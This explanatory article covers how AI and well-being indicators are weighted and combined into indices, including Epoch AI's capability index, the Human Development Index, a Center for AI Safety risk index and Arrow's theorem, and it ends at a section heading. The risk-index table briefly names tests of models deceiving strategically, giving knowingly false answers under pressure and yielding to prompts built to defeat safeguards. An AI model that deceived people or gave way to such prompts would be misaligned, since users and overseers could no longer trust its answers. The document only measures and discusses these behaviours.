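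Effective weights should not replace judgement, though. They describe an indicator's influence across a particular group of models. If every model in the group refuses 99% of requests for help with a biological weapon, the refusal test has almost no effective weight because it doesn't separate the models. But if the next model refused only half, that would be the most important result on the dashboard. For a single model, the nominal weights still determine how many points gained on one test offset a point lost on another. An evaluator should publish both nominal and effective weights and investigate large gaps between them, but should not automatically adjust the formula until they match.

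### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and nobody sets their weights by hand. A plain average would be unfair because few models have results on every benchmark, so a model with results only on hard benchmarks would look worse than one with results only on easy ones.

Epoch AI solves this with item response theory, which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied to safety questions, but it treats each benchmark as a single question. If models A and B have been tested on one benchmark, and B and C on another, B's two results help show how much harder the second benchmark is. Epoch AI can then compare A with C even though they have no benchmark in common.

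Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the score that model $m$ should get on benchmark $b$ as

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability, which Epoch AI publishes as the index. $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty. When the two are equal, the expected score is 50%. The slope $\alpha_b$ describes how quickly scores rise as models become more capable. The index page gives an example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes:

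| | WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks) | ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles) |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at capability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Increase in capability needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 points | About 13 points |

ARC-AGI sharply separates models whose ability is close to its difficulty, but gives little information about models far above or below that level. WeirdML separates models less sharply, but over a wider range of ability.

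A computer then finds values of all three parameters that fit the table of results. The equation uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding ten points to every model and every benchmark would not change its predictions. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Differences between scores are meaningful, but a single score or a ratio of two scores is not. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that a ten-point gain is, in theory, equally impressive anywhere on the scale, and that five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched.

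In November 2026 Epoch AI changed how it fits the equation. The new method is *Bayesian*, meaning that it produces a range of plausible values for each parameter and the probability of each value. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) says the change was made to get better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models. The calculation normally produces 4,000 complete sets of plausible values. If model A is more capable than model B in 3,200 of them, the probability that A is ahead is 80%. The published score is the average across all the sets, with an interval that has a 90% chance of containing the true value if the statistical model's assumptions are right.

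A week after the change, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174. GPT-6 Astra had scored 166 in September, under the earlier method. The eight-point difference may not all be progress, because the method changed and every new result can slightly shift the scores of older models too.

### The weights inside the index

Epoch AI does not publish a list of weights for the 41 benchmarks, and there could not be a single list, because a benchmark's influence differs from model to model. As an approximation, its influence on a model's estimated capability is proportional to

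$$\frac{\alpha_b^2 \, p(1-p)}{\sigma_b^2}$$

where $p$ is the model's expected score and $\sigma_b$ is the benchmark's noise when that score is 50%. Steep, reliable benchmarks count more, and so do benchmarks on which the model scores near the middle. Since $0.95 \times 0.05$ is about a fifth of $0.5 \times 0.5$, a benchmark on which a model scores 95% has about a fifth of the influence of a similar one on which it scores 50%. Saturated benchmarks therefore lose influence without anyone having to remove them.

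*A benchmark is a sensor* shows the loss of precision with a simplified version of the index. On the hardest private set of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, a score of 50% implies a capability of 161.6, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95% implies 176, give or take 4. The simplified version assumes results are equally noisy at every level. Epoch AI assumes less noise near 0% and 100%, which would make the margin at 95% a little over twice as wide as at 50%, instead of five times.

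Perfect scores cause another difficulty, because the statistical distribution that Epoch AI uses cannot produce exactly 100%. Epoch AI replaces them with 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects to how much depends on this choice. Under the equation, a score of 99.9% on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope corresponds to a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% corresponds to 22 points above it. Results on other benchmarks reduce the effect on the estimate, but a technical setting that few readers will notice shouldn't matter this much. Epoch AI requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% before it includes a model, which limits the problem.

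Difficulty estimates for new benchmarks are uncertain for the opposite reason. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the method, warns that the method probably overestimates how hard new benchmarks are, because few models have done well on them yet. Google DeepMind funded the paper, and some of DeepMind's safety researchers worked on it, but Epoch AI has full rights over the index.

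Choosing the benchmarks still involves a value judgement. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. Someone who cared mostly about medicine or teaching would choose different ones and get a different index from the same equation.

The method would also be a bad way to add safety to the index. It allows only positive slopes, so it assumes that more capable models do better on every benchmark. If a safety test had no relationship with capability, its fitted curve would be nearly flat, and the method would give its results almost no influence, as if they were noise. That is reasonable in an index of capability, but it makes the method unsuitable for combining all of a dashboard's results into an overall score.

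### One scale or four

A single capability scale also requires that a test which is harder for one test-taker be harder for all of them. This holds fairly well among AI models, but not when people take the tests too. Most people get nearly everything right on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models do better on the science questions than on the puzzles.

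Researchers who rebuilt the index in summer 2026 ran into this problem. To place people and models on one scale, they had to leave out eight benchmarks that people find easy. They then replaced the single capability with four, and let each benchmark draw on the four skills to different degrees. They named the skills after the benchmarks that depended on them most:

- *Fluid intelligence* covers abstract puzzles. Models had probably passed the average person but were still behind human experts.
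- *Scientific knowledge and reasoning* covers science questions and advanced mathematics. Models were above every human group, including committees of experts, though the questions reward a broad memory more than the ability to do research.
- *Agentic capabilities* covers long tasks such as software projects and freelance work. The best models were roughly level with a skilled generalist.
- *Legacy question answering* covers older tests. People were ahead, but only because nobody had run these tests on recent models.

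When the researchers used four skills instead of one, they were much better at predicting results they had held back from the calculation. So a statement such as "AI has overtaken human experts" could be right for one skill and wrong for another at the same time, which a single score would hide.

The evidence that more than one skill is needed is stronger than the evidence for these particular four. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a result, and the average test-taker had about six scores. Repeated runs of the calculation gave different sets of skills until the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as non-experts at everything and that a new model usually improves on the previous one in its family. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently on agentic capabilities. With three skills instead of four, the runs still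 gave different results.

There is also evidence of a second dimension among models alone. In a May 2026 comparison, Epoch AI found that Anthropic's Claude models had done better at software engineering and worse at mathematics than their general scores would predict across most generations, although the gap in mathematics may be narrowing. Epoch AI's separate scores for particular fields show such differences. They use the same scale as the general index, so a model with a mathematics score of 160 does as well in mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160.

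Safety is not one of the four skills. WMDP, a test of weapons-related knowledge, is one of the benchmarks that define the scientific skill, so a model that knows more about dangerous biology scores higher on that skill. That is correct for a measure of ability, but a safety evaluator would count the same result against the model. More dimensions give a better picture of what models can do, but someone still has to decide which abilities are desirable.

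### Weights set by hand

Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models, takes a more traditional approach with its Intelligence Index. Its staff choose the benchmarks and the weights. Version 4, from January 2026, gave equal weight to four categories: agents, coding, general ability and scientific reasoning.

Anyone who has the test results can recalculate such an index by hand and see which benchmark made the difference. A model's score also stays the same when a competitor releases a new model, whereas its score on Epoch AI's index can change. The disadvantage is that the nominal weights stay fixed as benchmarks age. Suppose two benchmarks have equal weights, and the leading models score between 93% and 95% on one and between 30% and 50% on the other. The first can separate the leading models' totals by at most one point, and the second by up to ten. The company has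 to notice this, replace the old benchmark and publish a new version, whose scores can't be compared with earlier ones.

Epoch AI's method is better for tracking capability over several years because it handles ageing benchmarks and missing results. Hand-set weights are better when people need to debate priorities, because everyone can see the weights. The choice matters less for an index of capability tests alone, because these tests correlate strongly and most sensible weights produce similar rankings. Weights matter much more when an index combines capability with safety, where the correlations are weak or negative.

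Hand-set weights can be unintentional. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (Roig, 2025) presents the Kamiwaza Agentic Merit Index, which tests AI agents on routine office work using 19 question templates in seven categories. The main score is the share of all answers that are correct, so each template has a weight of about 5%. Three categories consist of database tasks and contain eight templates, so databases make up 42% of the score, while file operations make up 11%. One easy database task makes up 21% by itself because it appears four times, with different instructions for formatting the answer. A company that mostly needs an agent to organise files could easily pick the wrong model from the total score, although the separate category results would help.

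### The weights in a dashboard

A dashboard has no formula for combining its indicators, but many readers will count how many look good. That count is an index that weights every indicator equally, so a domain's weight is the number of indicators it contains.

The UN group's proposal spreads its fourteen indicators of how people live now unevenly over eight domains. There are three for material conditions and work; two each for health, education, security and environmental quality; and one each for subjective well-being, social cohesion and the quality of institutions. Counting how many indicators improved therefore gives material conditions and work 21% of the weight and social cohesion, which is measured only by loneliness, 7%. The uneven spread reflects, at least in part, how long statisticians have been measuring each subject, and the group did not intend it as a ranking of importance.

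AI dashboards have the same bias, and it is probably stronger. About a third of the tests in Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are capability benchmarks. Many of these measure closely related skills, so an improvement in general ability improves dozens of results at once. An improvement in resistance to prompt injection might show up in only two or three. A reader who skims the card will think the models are much better overall, even if the safety results are flat.

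The simplest remedy is to give each domain one line in any summary, however many tests lie behind it. Within a domain, an evaluator can first average the tests that nearly always agree. In the worked example, this correction brought the safety test back to about half the influence. Evaluators still have to decide how much each domain matters, but a domain no longer gains weight just because more tests exist for it.

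The order of the domains also matters, because some readers stop early. Anthropic's card begins with catastrophic risks and cyberattacks and ends with capabilities. Someone who stops after 45 pages has read about weapons and hacking but has not reached the main capability benchmarks. In the reverse order, that reader would see 40 pages of benchmark scores and almost nothing about risk. A developer should set the order before the results arrive and keep it from one model to the next, because otherwise the domain with the best results will tend to come first.

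## Combining scores, and when a strength may offset a weakness

Statisticians call it *compensation* when a good score on one indicator offsets a bad score on another. The formula that combines the scores controls how much compensation an index allows. The index's weights set the rate at which a gain on one test offsets a loss on another, but choosing weights doesn't settle whether any gain should offset that loss.

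When a strength can offset a weakness, countries with different problems can get similar scores. This happens in the UN Development Programme's (UNDP) new Nature Relationship Index, which rates whether nature is accessible, respected and protected in each country. According to Xinhua's *Global human development progress hits historic low* (2026), the average score is 0.62 for countries with the lowest human development and 0.61 for those with the highest. People in poorer countries tend to live closer to nature, and their economies damage it less. Richer countries emit more per person but protect habitats better and give city dwellers more open space.

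### Four rules for the same scores

Suppose model A scores 90, 90, 90 and 30 on four tests, and model B scores 70 on all four. The table shows the results of applying four common rules to these scores.

| Rule | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i$ | 75 | 70 |
| Geometric mean | $\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} x_i\right)^{1/n}$ | 68.4 | 70 |
| Minimum | $\min(x_1,\dots,x_n)$ | 30 | 70 |
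| Threshold count, with $t = 60$ | Number of tests with $x_i \ge t$ | 3 | 4 |

A wins on the arithmetic mean and loses on the other three. Neither result is wrong. If the tests cover four programming languages and a company never uses the fourth, it should buy A. If the fourth test measures whether the model refuses to help with a biological weapon, A's excellent results on the others should not offset its weakness on that one.

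The arithmetic mean allows full compensation, since a point is worth the same on every test. The geometric mean responds to percentage changes, so a point is worth more where the score is low. For A, one extra point on the weakest test counts as much as three on one of the strong tests. The geometric mean is still lenient, since A would draw level with B if A's weakest score rose from 30 to 33.

With the minimum, a strength cannot offset a weakness, but every score except the lowest is ignored. A model that scores 30 on everything gets the same result as A. The minimum is also sensitive to noise. If a model's true score is 70 on each of 20 tests and every result has a standard error of 2 points, the lowest of the 20 results will be about 66 on average. Adding more tests would lower the minimum further, even though the model had not changed.

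A threshold count ignores how far a score is from the threshold, and moving the threshold can change the winner. B passes more tests than A with a threshold of 60, but with a threshold of 80, A passes three and B passes none.

A gate is a threshold on one indicator that a model must meet regardless of its other scores. Model A fails any gate above 30 on the fourth test, and model B passes any gate up to 70. Unlike the means, a gate doesn't rank the models that pass it, so an evaluator can use a gate together with a mean.

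### Why the Human Development Index changed its formula

The best-documented change in how an index combines scores is in the Human Development Index. Until 2010, UNDP took the arithmetic mean of three scores, for health, education and income, and then it switched to the geometric mean. *Recasting Human Development Measures* (Anand, 2018) quotes UNDP's reasons at the time. Poor performance in any dimension would show directly in the index, there would no longer be "perfect substitutability" between dimensions, and the index would capture how well rounded a country's performance was. The economist Meghnad Desai had made a similar argument in 1991, a year after the index first appeared.

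UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) give the current formula:

$$\text{HDI} = \left(I_{\text{health}} \times I_{\text{education}} \times I_{\text{income}}\right)^{1/3}$$

Each score runs from 0 to 1 between fixed end points. A life expectancy of 20 years gives a health score of 0, and 85 years gives 1. The income scale runs from $100 to $75,000 per person and is logarithmic, because an extra dollar matters less to someone with a higher income.

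In 2023 Benin had a life expectancy of 60.8 years and an income of $3,806 per person. Its scores were 0.628 for health, 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income, which gives an index of 0.515. The arithmetic mean would have been 0.525. The difference is 0.01, while the global index rose by only 0.001 in 2025, according to UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026). A reader who compared figures from before and after a change of formula could easily mistake the change for several years of progress or decline.

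Within education, UNDP uses the arithmetic mean, rather than the geometric mean, to combine the schooling adults have had with the schooling children can expect. Many developing countries whose adults had little schooling are now trying to get every child into a classroom, and UNDP considers it right that high expected schooling for children can fully offset low schooling among adults.

The Human Development Index counts income only up to $75,000 per person, so Norway, Qatar and seven other countries could not offset weaker health or education with further growth. A similar cap would be useful in AI evaluation. An evaluator could decide that speed or fluency beyond some level earns no further credit.

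### Fifty-one cents for a year of life

The new formula had a side effect that UNDP had not discussed. An index that combines income with life expectancy puts an implicit price on a year of life, namely the extra income that would keep the index constant if life expectancy fell by one year. Under the geometric mean, for small changes, that price is

$$\text{price} = \frac{Y \ln(Y/Y_{\min})}{L - L_{\min}}$$

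where $Y$ is income per person, $L$ is life expectancy, and $Y_{\min}$ and $L_{\min}$ are the lower end points of the two scales.

In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2011) calculated how much extra annual income per person would offset the loss of a year of life expectancy in each country's score. The amount was $0.51 in Zimbabwe, the poorest country, which was less than 0.3% of average income there. It was $5.51 in Liberia and about $9,000 in the richest countries. Zimbabwe could therefore have raised its score through a policy that cut life expectancy by a year, as long as the policy also raised annual income by 52 cents per person.

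Zimbabwe's price was so low because its income, $176 per person, was barely above the $163 that then counted as zero. The formula multiplies by the logarithm of 176/163, which is only 0.077. Ravallion, quoted by Anand, later calculated that people in Zimbabwe would have to live 154 years for the country to catch up with the next lowest, the Democratic Republic of Congo, if nothing else changed.

The old formula also put a higher price on a year of life in rich countries, because it too used the logarithm of income. But that price was the same percentage of income everywhere. The richest country's income was 460 times the poorest country's, so the price of a year of life was 460 times as high there under the old formula, compared with more than 17,000 times as high under the new one.

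Francisco Rodríguez, UNDP's head of research on the report, replied in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* (2010) that Ravallion had misread the index. He argued that it measures capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be, rather than welfare, so its trade-offs do not show what anything is worth. In his view, the large differences show only that extra income does little for people's capabilities in rich countries. He added that the practical effect was modest, since Africa's score was 62.3% of the world average under the new formula and would have been 64.1% under the old one.

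Ravallion's rejoinder is hard to answer. UNDP had changed the formula because it disliked perfect substitution, and how much substitution to allow is a question about trade-offs. In *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, Ravallion (2010) agreed that the old rule was dubious but preferred an index by the economist Satya Chakravarty, which applies diminishing returns to each dimension separately and then adds the results. This limits substitution without making an extra year of life count for less in a poor country.

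Later work partly vindicates UNDP's formula. *Functionings, Capabilities and the 2010 Human Development Index* found that the rival formulas rank countries similarly, and that where they differ, UNDP's arguably fits the index's purpose better. *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* concluded that Chakravarty's formulas imply more sensible trade-offs, but UNDP's produces more sensible rankings. A formula can therefore be acceptable for ranking countries and still be a very poor guide to policy in one of them.

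Anand would return to the arithmetic mean, on the principle that an extra year of life should add the same amount to the index wherever a person lives. Anand also points out that a single zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other scores are. If a country scores 0.5, 0.4 and 0, its index is 0, and raising the 0.5 to 0.8 does not change it.

The geometric mean distorts trade-offs most when a score is close to zero. With today's end points, the effect is small for Benin, where a year of life is priced at about $340 under the geometric mean and $390 under the arithmetic mean. But AI evaluators often see scores near zero, because a good new benchmark is one that models mostly fail. A model that scores 1, 80 and 80 has a geometric mean of 18.6. Raising both 80s to 100 would bring it to 21.5, but raising the 1 to a 2 would bring it to 23.4. One lucky answer on the hardest test could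 therefore raise the combined score more than perfect results on the other two.

### Penalising imbalance and counting shortfalls

Two other methods from well-being statistics restrict compensation without multiplying scores. The Italian statisticians Matteo Mazziotta and Adriano Pareto start with the arithmetic mean and subtract a penalty for uneven scores:

$$\text{index} = M - \frac{S^2}{M}$$

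$M$ is the mean of one unit's scores and $S$ is their standard deviation. B's scores are all equal, so it has no penalty and its index equals its mean of 70. A has a mean of 75 and a variance of 675, so its penalty is 9 and its index is 66.

The penalty is easy to explain and a zero does not wipe out the total, but the index can rise when a score falls. Suppose a model scores 90 on one test and 20 on three others. Its mean is 37.5, its penalty is 24.5, and its index is 13.0. If its best score drops to 80, the index rises to 15.7 because the scores are more even. Mazziotta and Pareto avoid this by first rescaling the data so that most values lie between about 70 and 130, where imbalance is small compared with the mean. An evaluator who applied the penalty to raw percentages could reward a developer for making a model worse at what it does best. The geometric mean does not have this problem,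 because lowering a score can never raise it.

The Multidimensional Poverty Index, which UNDP also publishes, counts shortfalls instead. It has ten indicators in three dimensions: nutrition and child mortality for health, years of schooling and school attendance for education, and six for living standards, such as electricity and drinking water. A household has a shortfall on an indicator if it falls below a set minimum. The dimensions have equal weight, split evenly among their indicators, so nutrition counts for one sixth of the total and electricity for one eighteenth. A household is poor if its weighted shortfalls add up to at least one third. The index multiplies the share of people who are poor by their average weighted shortfall. If 20% of people are poor and they have half of the weighted shortfalls on average, the index is 0.10.

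A household gets no credit for exceeding the minimum, so a comfortable house can't cancel out a malnourished child. The count also records each household's shortfalls, which helps a government decide what to do. Some compensation remains, though, because a household whose only shortfall is a malnourished child scores one sixth and does not count as poor.

With a minimum of 60 on each of four equally weighted tests, model A would also pass under the one-third rule, because it falls short on only a quarter of them. That may be fine when the tests cover ordinary skills. For dangerous abilities and safeguards, a single shortfall has to be enough to fail the model.

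### The Center for AI Safety's Risk Index

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation in the United States, launched a public dashboard of frontier models in late 2025. One of its rankings is a Risk Index, which averages six tests on a scale from 0 to 100 where lower is safer. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes them:

| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
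| Virology Capabilities Test, refusal set | How useful the model is on biology questions that could help an attacker |
| Agent Red Teaming | How well it withstands prompts written to defeat its safeguards |
| Humanity's Last Exam, miscalibration | How overconfident it is on difficult academic questions |
| MASK | How easily pressure makes it give answers it knows are false |
| Machiavelli | Whether it deceives strategically in text-based scenarios |
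| TextQuests Harm | How likely it is to do intentional harm in text adventure games |

Each test has one sixth of the weight, so a 20-point improvement in calibration cancels out a 20-point deterioration in refusing virology questions. Suppose one model has a risk score of 10 on virology and 70 on miscalibration, another has 70 and 10, and the two are equal on the other four tests. They have the same Risk Index, even though the second could help someone make a pathogen and the first is a nuisance to students, who will sometimes believe a confident wrong answer.

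On a risk scale, switching to the geometric mean would make matters worse, because it emphasises low numbers, which are the good ones. If we turn the scores of models A and B into risks by subtracting them from 100, A has risks of 10, 10, 10 and 70, and B has 30 on every test. The arithmetic mean gives A a risk of 25. The geometric mean gives it 16.3, against 30 for B, so the model with the dangerous weakness appears to have just over half the risk of the other. A model with zero risk on any one test would get a perfect index whatever its risks on the others. An evaluator has to flip the scale so that high is good before using the geometric mean, or report the highest risk instead of the lowest score. For the same reason, the Mazziotta-Pareto method adds its penalty instead of subtracting it when high numbers are bad.

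The average is still a reasonable rough guide for comparing models from different companies, and the Center for AI Safety made a good choice in separating it from capability. Its dashboard ranks models separately on text, vision and risk. At launch, Google's Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on both capability rankings and ninth on risk, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the best Risk Index, 33.6. A single overall score could have put Gemini 3 Pro at the top. For a release decision, though, the virology and jailbreak results need their own limits.

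### Ten abilities in one percentage

The Center for AI Safety dashboard also tracks progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), using a definition that its director, Dan Hendrycks, and many co-authors proposed in October 2025. They define AGI as AI that matches the cognitive range and skill of a well-educated adult. Their test covers ten domains from a standard psychological theory of human abilities, including knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, memory and speed. Each domain counts for 10% of the total AGI score. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored a little under 60%, even though it got zero for storing new long-term memories.

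*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) describes this definition as non-compensatory "in spirit", since strengths elsewhere should not hide a severe deficit. But the arithmetic is fully compensatory, so a model could reach 90% with no long-term memory storage. Only a score close to 100% guarantees that there is no serious gap.

Fares Fourati soon proposed a different way to score the same ten domains, using generalised means. These form a family of formulas with one adjustable number, $p$:

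$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

With $p = 1$ this is the arithmetic mean. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and as $p$ falls towards minus infinity it approaches the minimum. At $p = -1$ it is the harmonic mean, the formula behind the F1 score. Lower values of $p$ allow less compensation:

| $p$ | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (arithmetic) | 75 | 70 |
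| 0 (geometric) | 68.4 | 70 |
| −1 (harmonic) | 60 | 70 |
| −∞ (minimum) | 30 | 70 |

Fourati's score averages the results as $p$ goes from 1 down to −1, which gives A about 68 and leaves B at 70. GPT-5 scored about 24% by this method, less than half the original figure.

Both percentages for GPT-5 come from the same ten results, so no further testing could show which is right. The arithmetic mean describes how much of the list a model has covered, while the lower figure describes how close it is to being good at everything. Fourati's version fits the name better, since "general" suggests being good at everything. However, it depends heavily on a single zero, for memory, which makes the result zero whenever $p$ is 0 or below, or half of the range. A small improvement in memory could therefore raise it a lot.

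As with weights, an evaluator can publish the value of $p$ at which two models swap ranks. A leads B when $p$ is above about 0.21. A reader who would accept nearly full compensation should prefer A, and anyone stricter should prefer B.

Chojecki's scale for AI agents combines a weighted geometric mean of ten axes with minimum thresholds for each level. One of the axes is embodiment, the ability to act through a robot or other machine. With a plain geometric mean, an agent without a body would score zero overall, however well it performed on a computer. Anyone using such a formula has to decide whether every axis is essential.

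### What Arrow's theorem rules out

An evaluator could avoid many of these problems by ignoring the sizes of scores. Each test would rank the models, and a voting rule would merge the rankings. Homicides and incomes, or virology and coding, would then need no common scale. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that this approach has a limit of its own. With three or more candidates, no rule for merging rankings can meet all of these conditions:

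- It produces a consistent overall ranking for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone ranks X above Y, so does the overall ranking.
- No single voter always determines the result.
- The order of X and Y depends only on how voters rank X against Y, and not on where they put Z.

In a benchmark, the models are the candidates and the tests are the voters. Majority voting between pairs of models meets the last three conditions but can fail the first. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, give an example from the formal logic questions in MMLU, the broad knowledge exam:

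| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length of answer (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Higher accuracy, shorter times and shorter answers count as better. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Each model loses to another on two of the three measures, so a majority vote produces no winner. Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the exam's 57 subjects.

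A popular way to avoid cycles is to rank models by win rate, the share of all comparisons with other models that a model wins, but this violates the last condition. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) shows this with three models and nine tests. Four tests rank the models 1, 2, 3. Three rank them 2, 3, 1, and two rank them 3, 1, 2. Models 1 and 2 tie, with 10 wins each out of 18. A fourth model is then added, which loses to model 2 on all nine tests but beats model 1 on three. Model 2 now has 19 wins out of 27 and model 1 has 16, although the order of the two is unchanged on every test.

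Arrow's theorem does not apply to averages of scores, because averages use the sizes of the gaps between scores, which rankings discard. But averaging requires the evaluator to choose a common scale, which is difficult.

### Diverse benchmarks and unstable rankings

To find out how much such instability matters in practice, Zhang and Hardt measured two properties of a benchmark. Its *diversity* is how much its tests disagree about the ranking of models, from 0 for complete agreement to 1 for the disagreement expected from random rankings. Its *sensitivity* is how far the overall ranking could move after changes that preserve the order of models on each test.

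For seven benchmarks that average scores, the change was to replace some of a test's answer key with random labels, which shrinks the gaps between models on that test without reordering them. A computer then searched for the mixture of changes that disturbed the overall ranking most. Diversity and sensitivity correlated at 0.96. SuperGLUE, a set of similar language tasks, had a diversity of 0.13, and no model could move by more than a third of the ranking. The Open LLM Leaderboard, whose six tests ranged from common sense to mathematics, had a diversity of 0.82, and one of its 100 models could move by about 85 places.

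For eleven benchmarks that merge rankings, Zhang and Hardt took the top fifth of the models and searched for weaker models that would change their order if added. The correlation was lower, at 0.61, partly because some results were missing. Even so, in more than half of the benchmarks, at least one leading model could move by at least half the length of the ranking.

These are worst cases found by an algorithm, and ordinary updates will usually change the ranking less. Part of the trade-off also follows from logic. Adding random labels to a test has the same effect on the ranking as reducing its weight, and changing the weights can alter the order if, and only if, the tests rank the models differently. The result is therefore a reason to distrust a single ranking built from tests as different as those on a release dashboard. It is not a reason to prefer narrow benchmarks, because their rankings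 may be stable only because they measure the same thing many times.

Gordienko and colleagues are more hopeful, because Arrow's theorem requires a rule that works for every possible combination of rankings, and real tests do not produce every combination. Majority voting works if, for example, the models can be lined up, perhaps from small to large, so that each measure ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it. It also works if any two measures disagree about at most one pair of models.

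They checked how often majority voting gave a consistent ranking on MMLU, using 83 groups of models. With three measures of accuracy, it always did. With two measures of accuracy and one of efficiency, it did so 99.94% of the time, and with one of accuracy and two of efficiency, it did so 80.84% of the time. Rankings are consistent more often when the measures resemble one another than when they conflict, which agrees with Zhang and Hardt's finding.

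They advise evaluators to check whether majority voting gives a consistent ranking before publishing one. If it doesn't, one model may still beat every other, and the evaluator can report that winner. If no model does, the evaluator can report the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it, and let readers choose from the group according to their priorities. On 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning results, majority voting gave a full ranking for 40, a clear winner for another 21, and a shortlist for 18 of the remaining 19.

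A shortlist is less misleading than a ranking that depends on which other models were included. But consistency doesn't stop a strength from offsetting a weakness, and majority voting allows more of this than any of the means. A beats B on three of the four tests, so A wins the vote by three to one, and it would still win if it scored zero on the fourth.

### A different rule at each level

An evaluator can use different rules to combine different scores. UNDP does this in the Human Development Index, which uses an arithmetic mean within education, a geometric mean across dimensions and a cap on income.

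An arithmetic mean suits tests of the same skill, such as two sets of coding problems, where a weak result on one is partly bad luck. It is a poor choice for tests that catch opposite mistakes. A model that refuses every request scores 100 on refusing harmful ones and 0 on answering harmless ones. The arithmetic mean gives it 50, the same as a model that gets half of each right, while the geometric mean gives it 0. For a model that scores 95 and 80, the arithmetic mean is 87.5 and the geometric mean is 87.2, so using the geometric mean barely lowers a well-balanced model's score.

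Averaging scores across domains can have the same problem as weighting them by customers' preferences, because the people harmed may get none of the benefit. A hospital shut down by a cyberattack gains nothing from the attacker's model being good at mathematics, so an evaluator should keep the cyber result out of any average and use it as a separate pass/fail gate.

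## Displaying the results and keeping them current

Results that an evaluator reports separately, rather than averaging, are useful only if readers can find them and know how old they are. The ONS displayed its well-being measures on a wheel in the mid-2010s and moved them to a web dashboard in 2017. In 2026 it decided to update the full set only once a year.

### The wheel of measures

The ONS published its wheel, a round chart, every March and September. The September 2016 wheel groups the measures by domain and gives the latest value of each. It also labels each measure's change since the previous year as "improved", "little or no overall change", "deteriorated" or "not assessed". An interactive web version added a chart of each measure over time.

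The ONS's *Life in the UK, 2016*, published in March 2016, reported that national well-being had improved overall. It covered 41 measures, but two of them, healthy life expectancy and feeling safe after dark, had separate results for men and women, making 43 assessments. Over three years, 17 had improved, 8 had deteriorated and 11 had stayed the same. The ONS left the other seven blank, either because it had nothing to compare them with or because it was unclear whether a change was good or bad.

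The counts also depended on the period and the edition, as the March figures and those in ONS's September 2016 update show:

| Edition and comparison | Improved | No overall change | Deteriorated | Not assessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March, over one year | 17 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| March, over three years | 17 | 11 | 8 | 7 |
| September, over one year | 10 | 22 | 4 | 7 |
| September, over three years | 22 | 5 | 8 | 8 |

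The ONS offered the September wheel in a "print and keep" version. It used the one-year comparison and so showed little change, although half of the assessments showed an improvement over three years. The ONS had also redefined several indicators since March. Its measures of satisfaction with health, work, leisure and income had previously included people who were "somewhat" satisfied, but now counted only those who were "mostly" or "completely" satisfied. The rise from 17 improvements to 22 therefore mixes new data with new definitions. The ONS explained this in a background note, which someone with only the printed wheel would not have seen.

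In the March edition, most of the measures that improved were objective, and most of those that deteriorated were subjective. Healthy life expectancy had risen, for example, while the share of people satisfied with their health had fallen from 66.3% to 57.8% in three years. Readers could see both changes on the wheel but not in the counts.

In *Reinventing the 'Well-being' Wheel* (2017), the ONS said it dropped the wheel because the graphic didn't work on smart devices and was often out of date soon after publication. Some of its figures were already old when published. The March 2016 edition, for example, used healthy life expectancy for 2009 to 2011 and a 2011 survey of satisfaction with family life.

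The web dashboard that replaced it went live in April 2017. Where possible, its figures updated automatically when the original source published new data. The designers watched people use it and made late changes to the buttons and page navigation, according to ONS's *Reinventing the Wheel* (2017).

A chart can still exclude some readers. The ONS (2022) hid the main graphic of a later version from the screen readers that blind people use. Those readers instead got a sentence with the number of measures that had improved or deteriorated, and the individual results were in a separate file. An ordinary table on the page would have given everyone the same information.

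### The order of the axes on a radar chart

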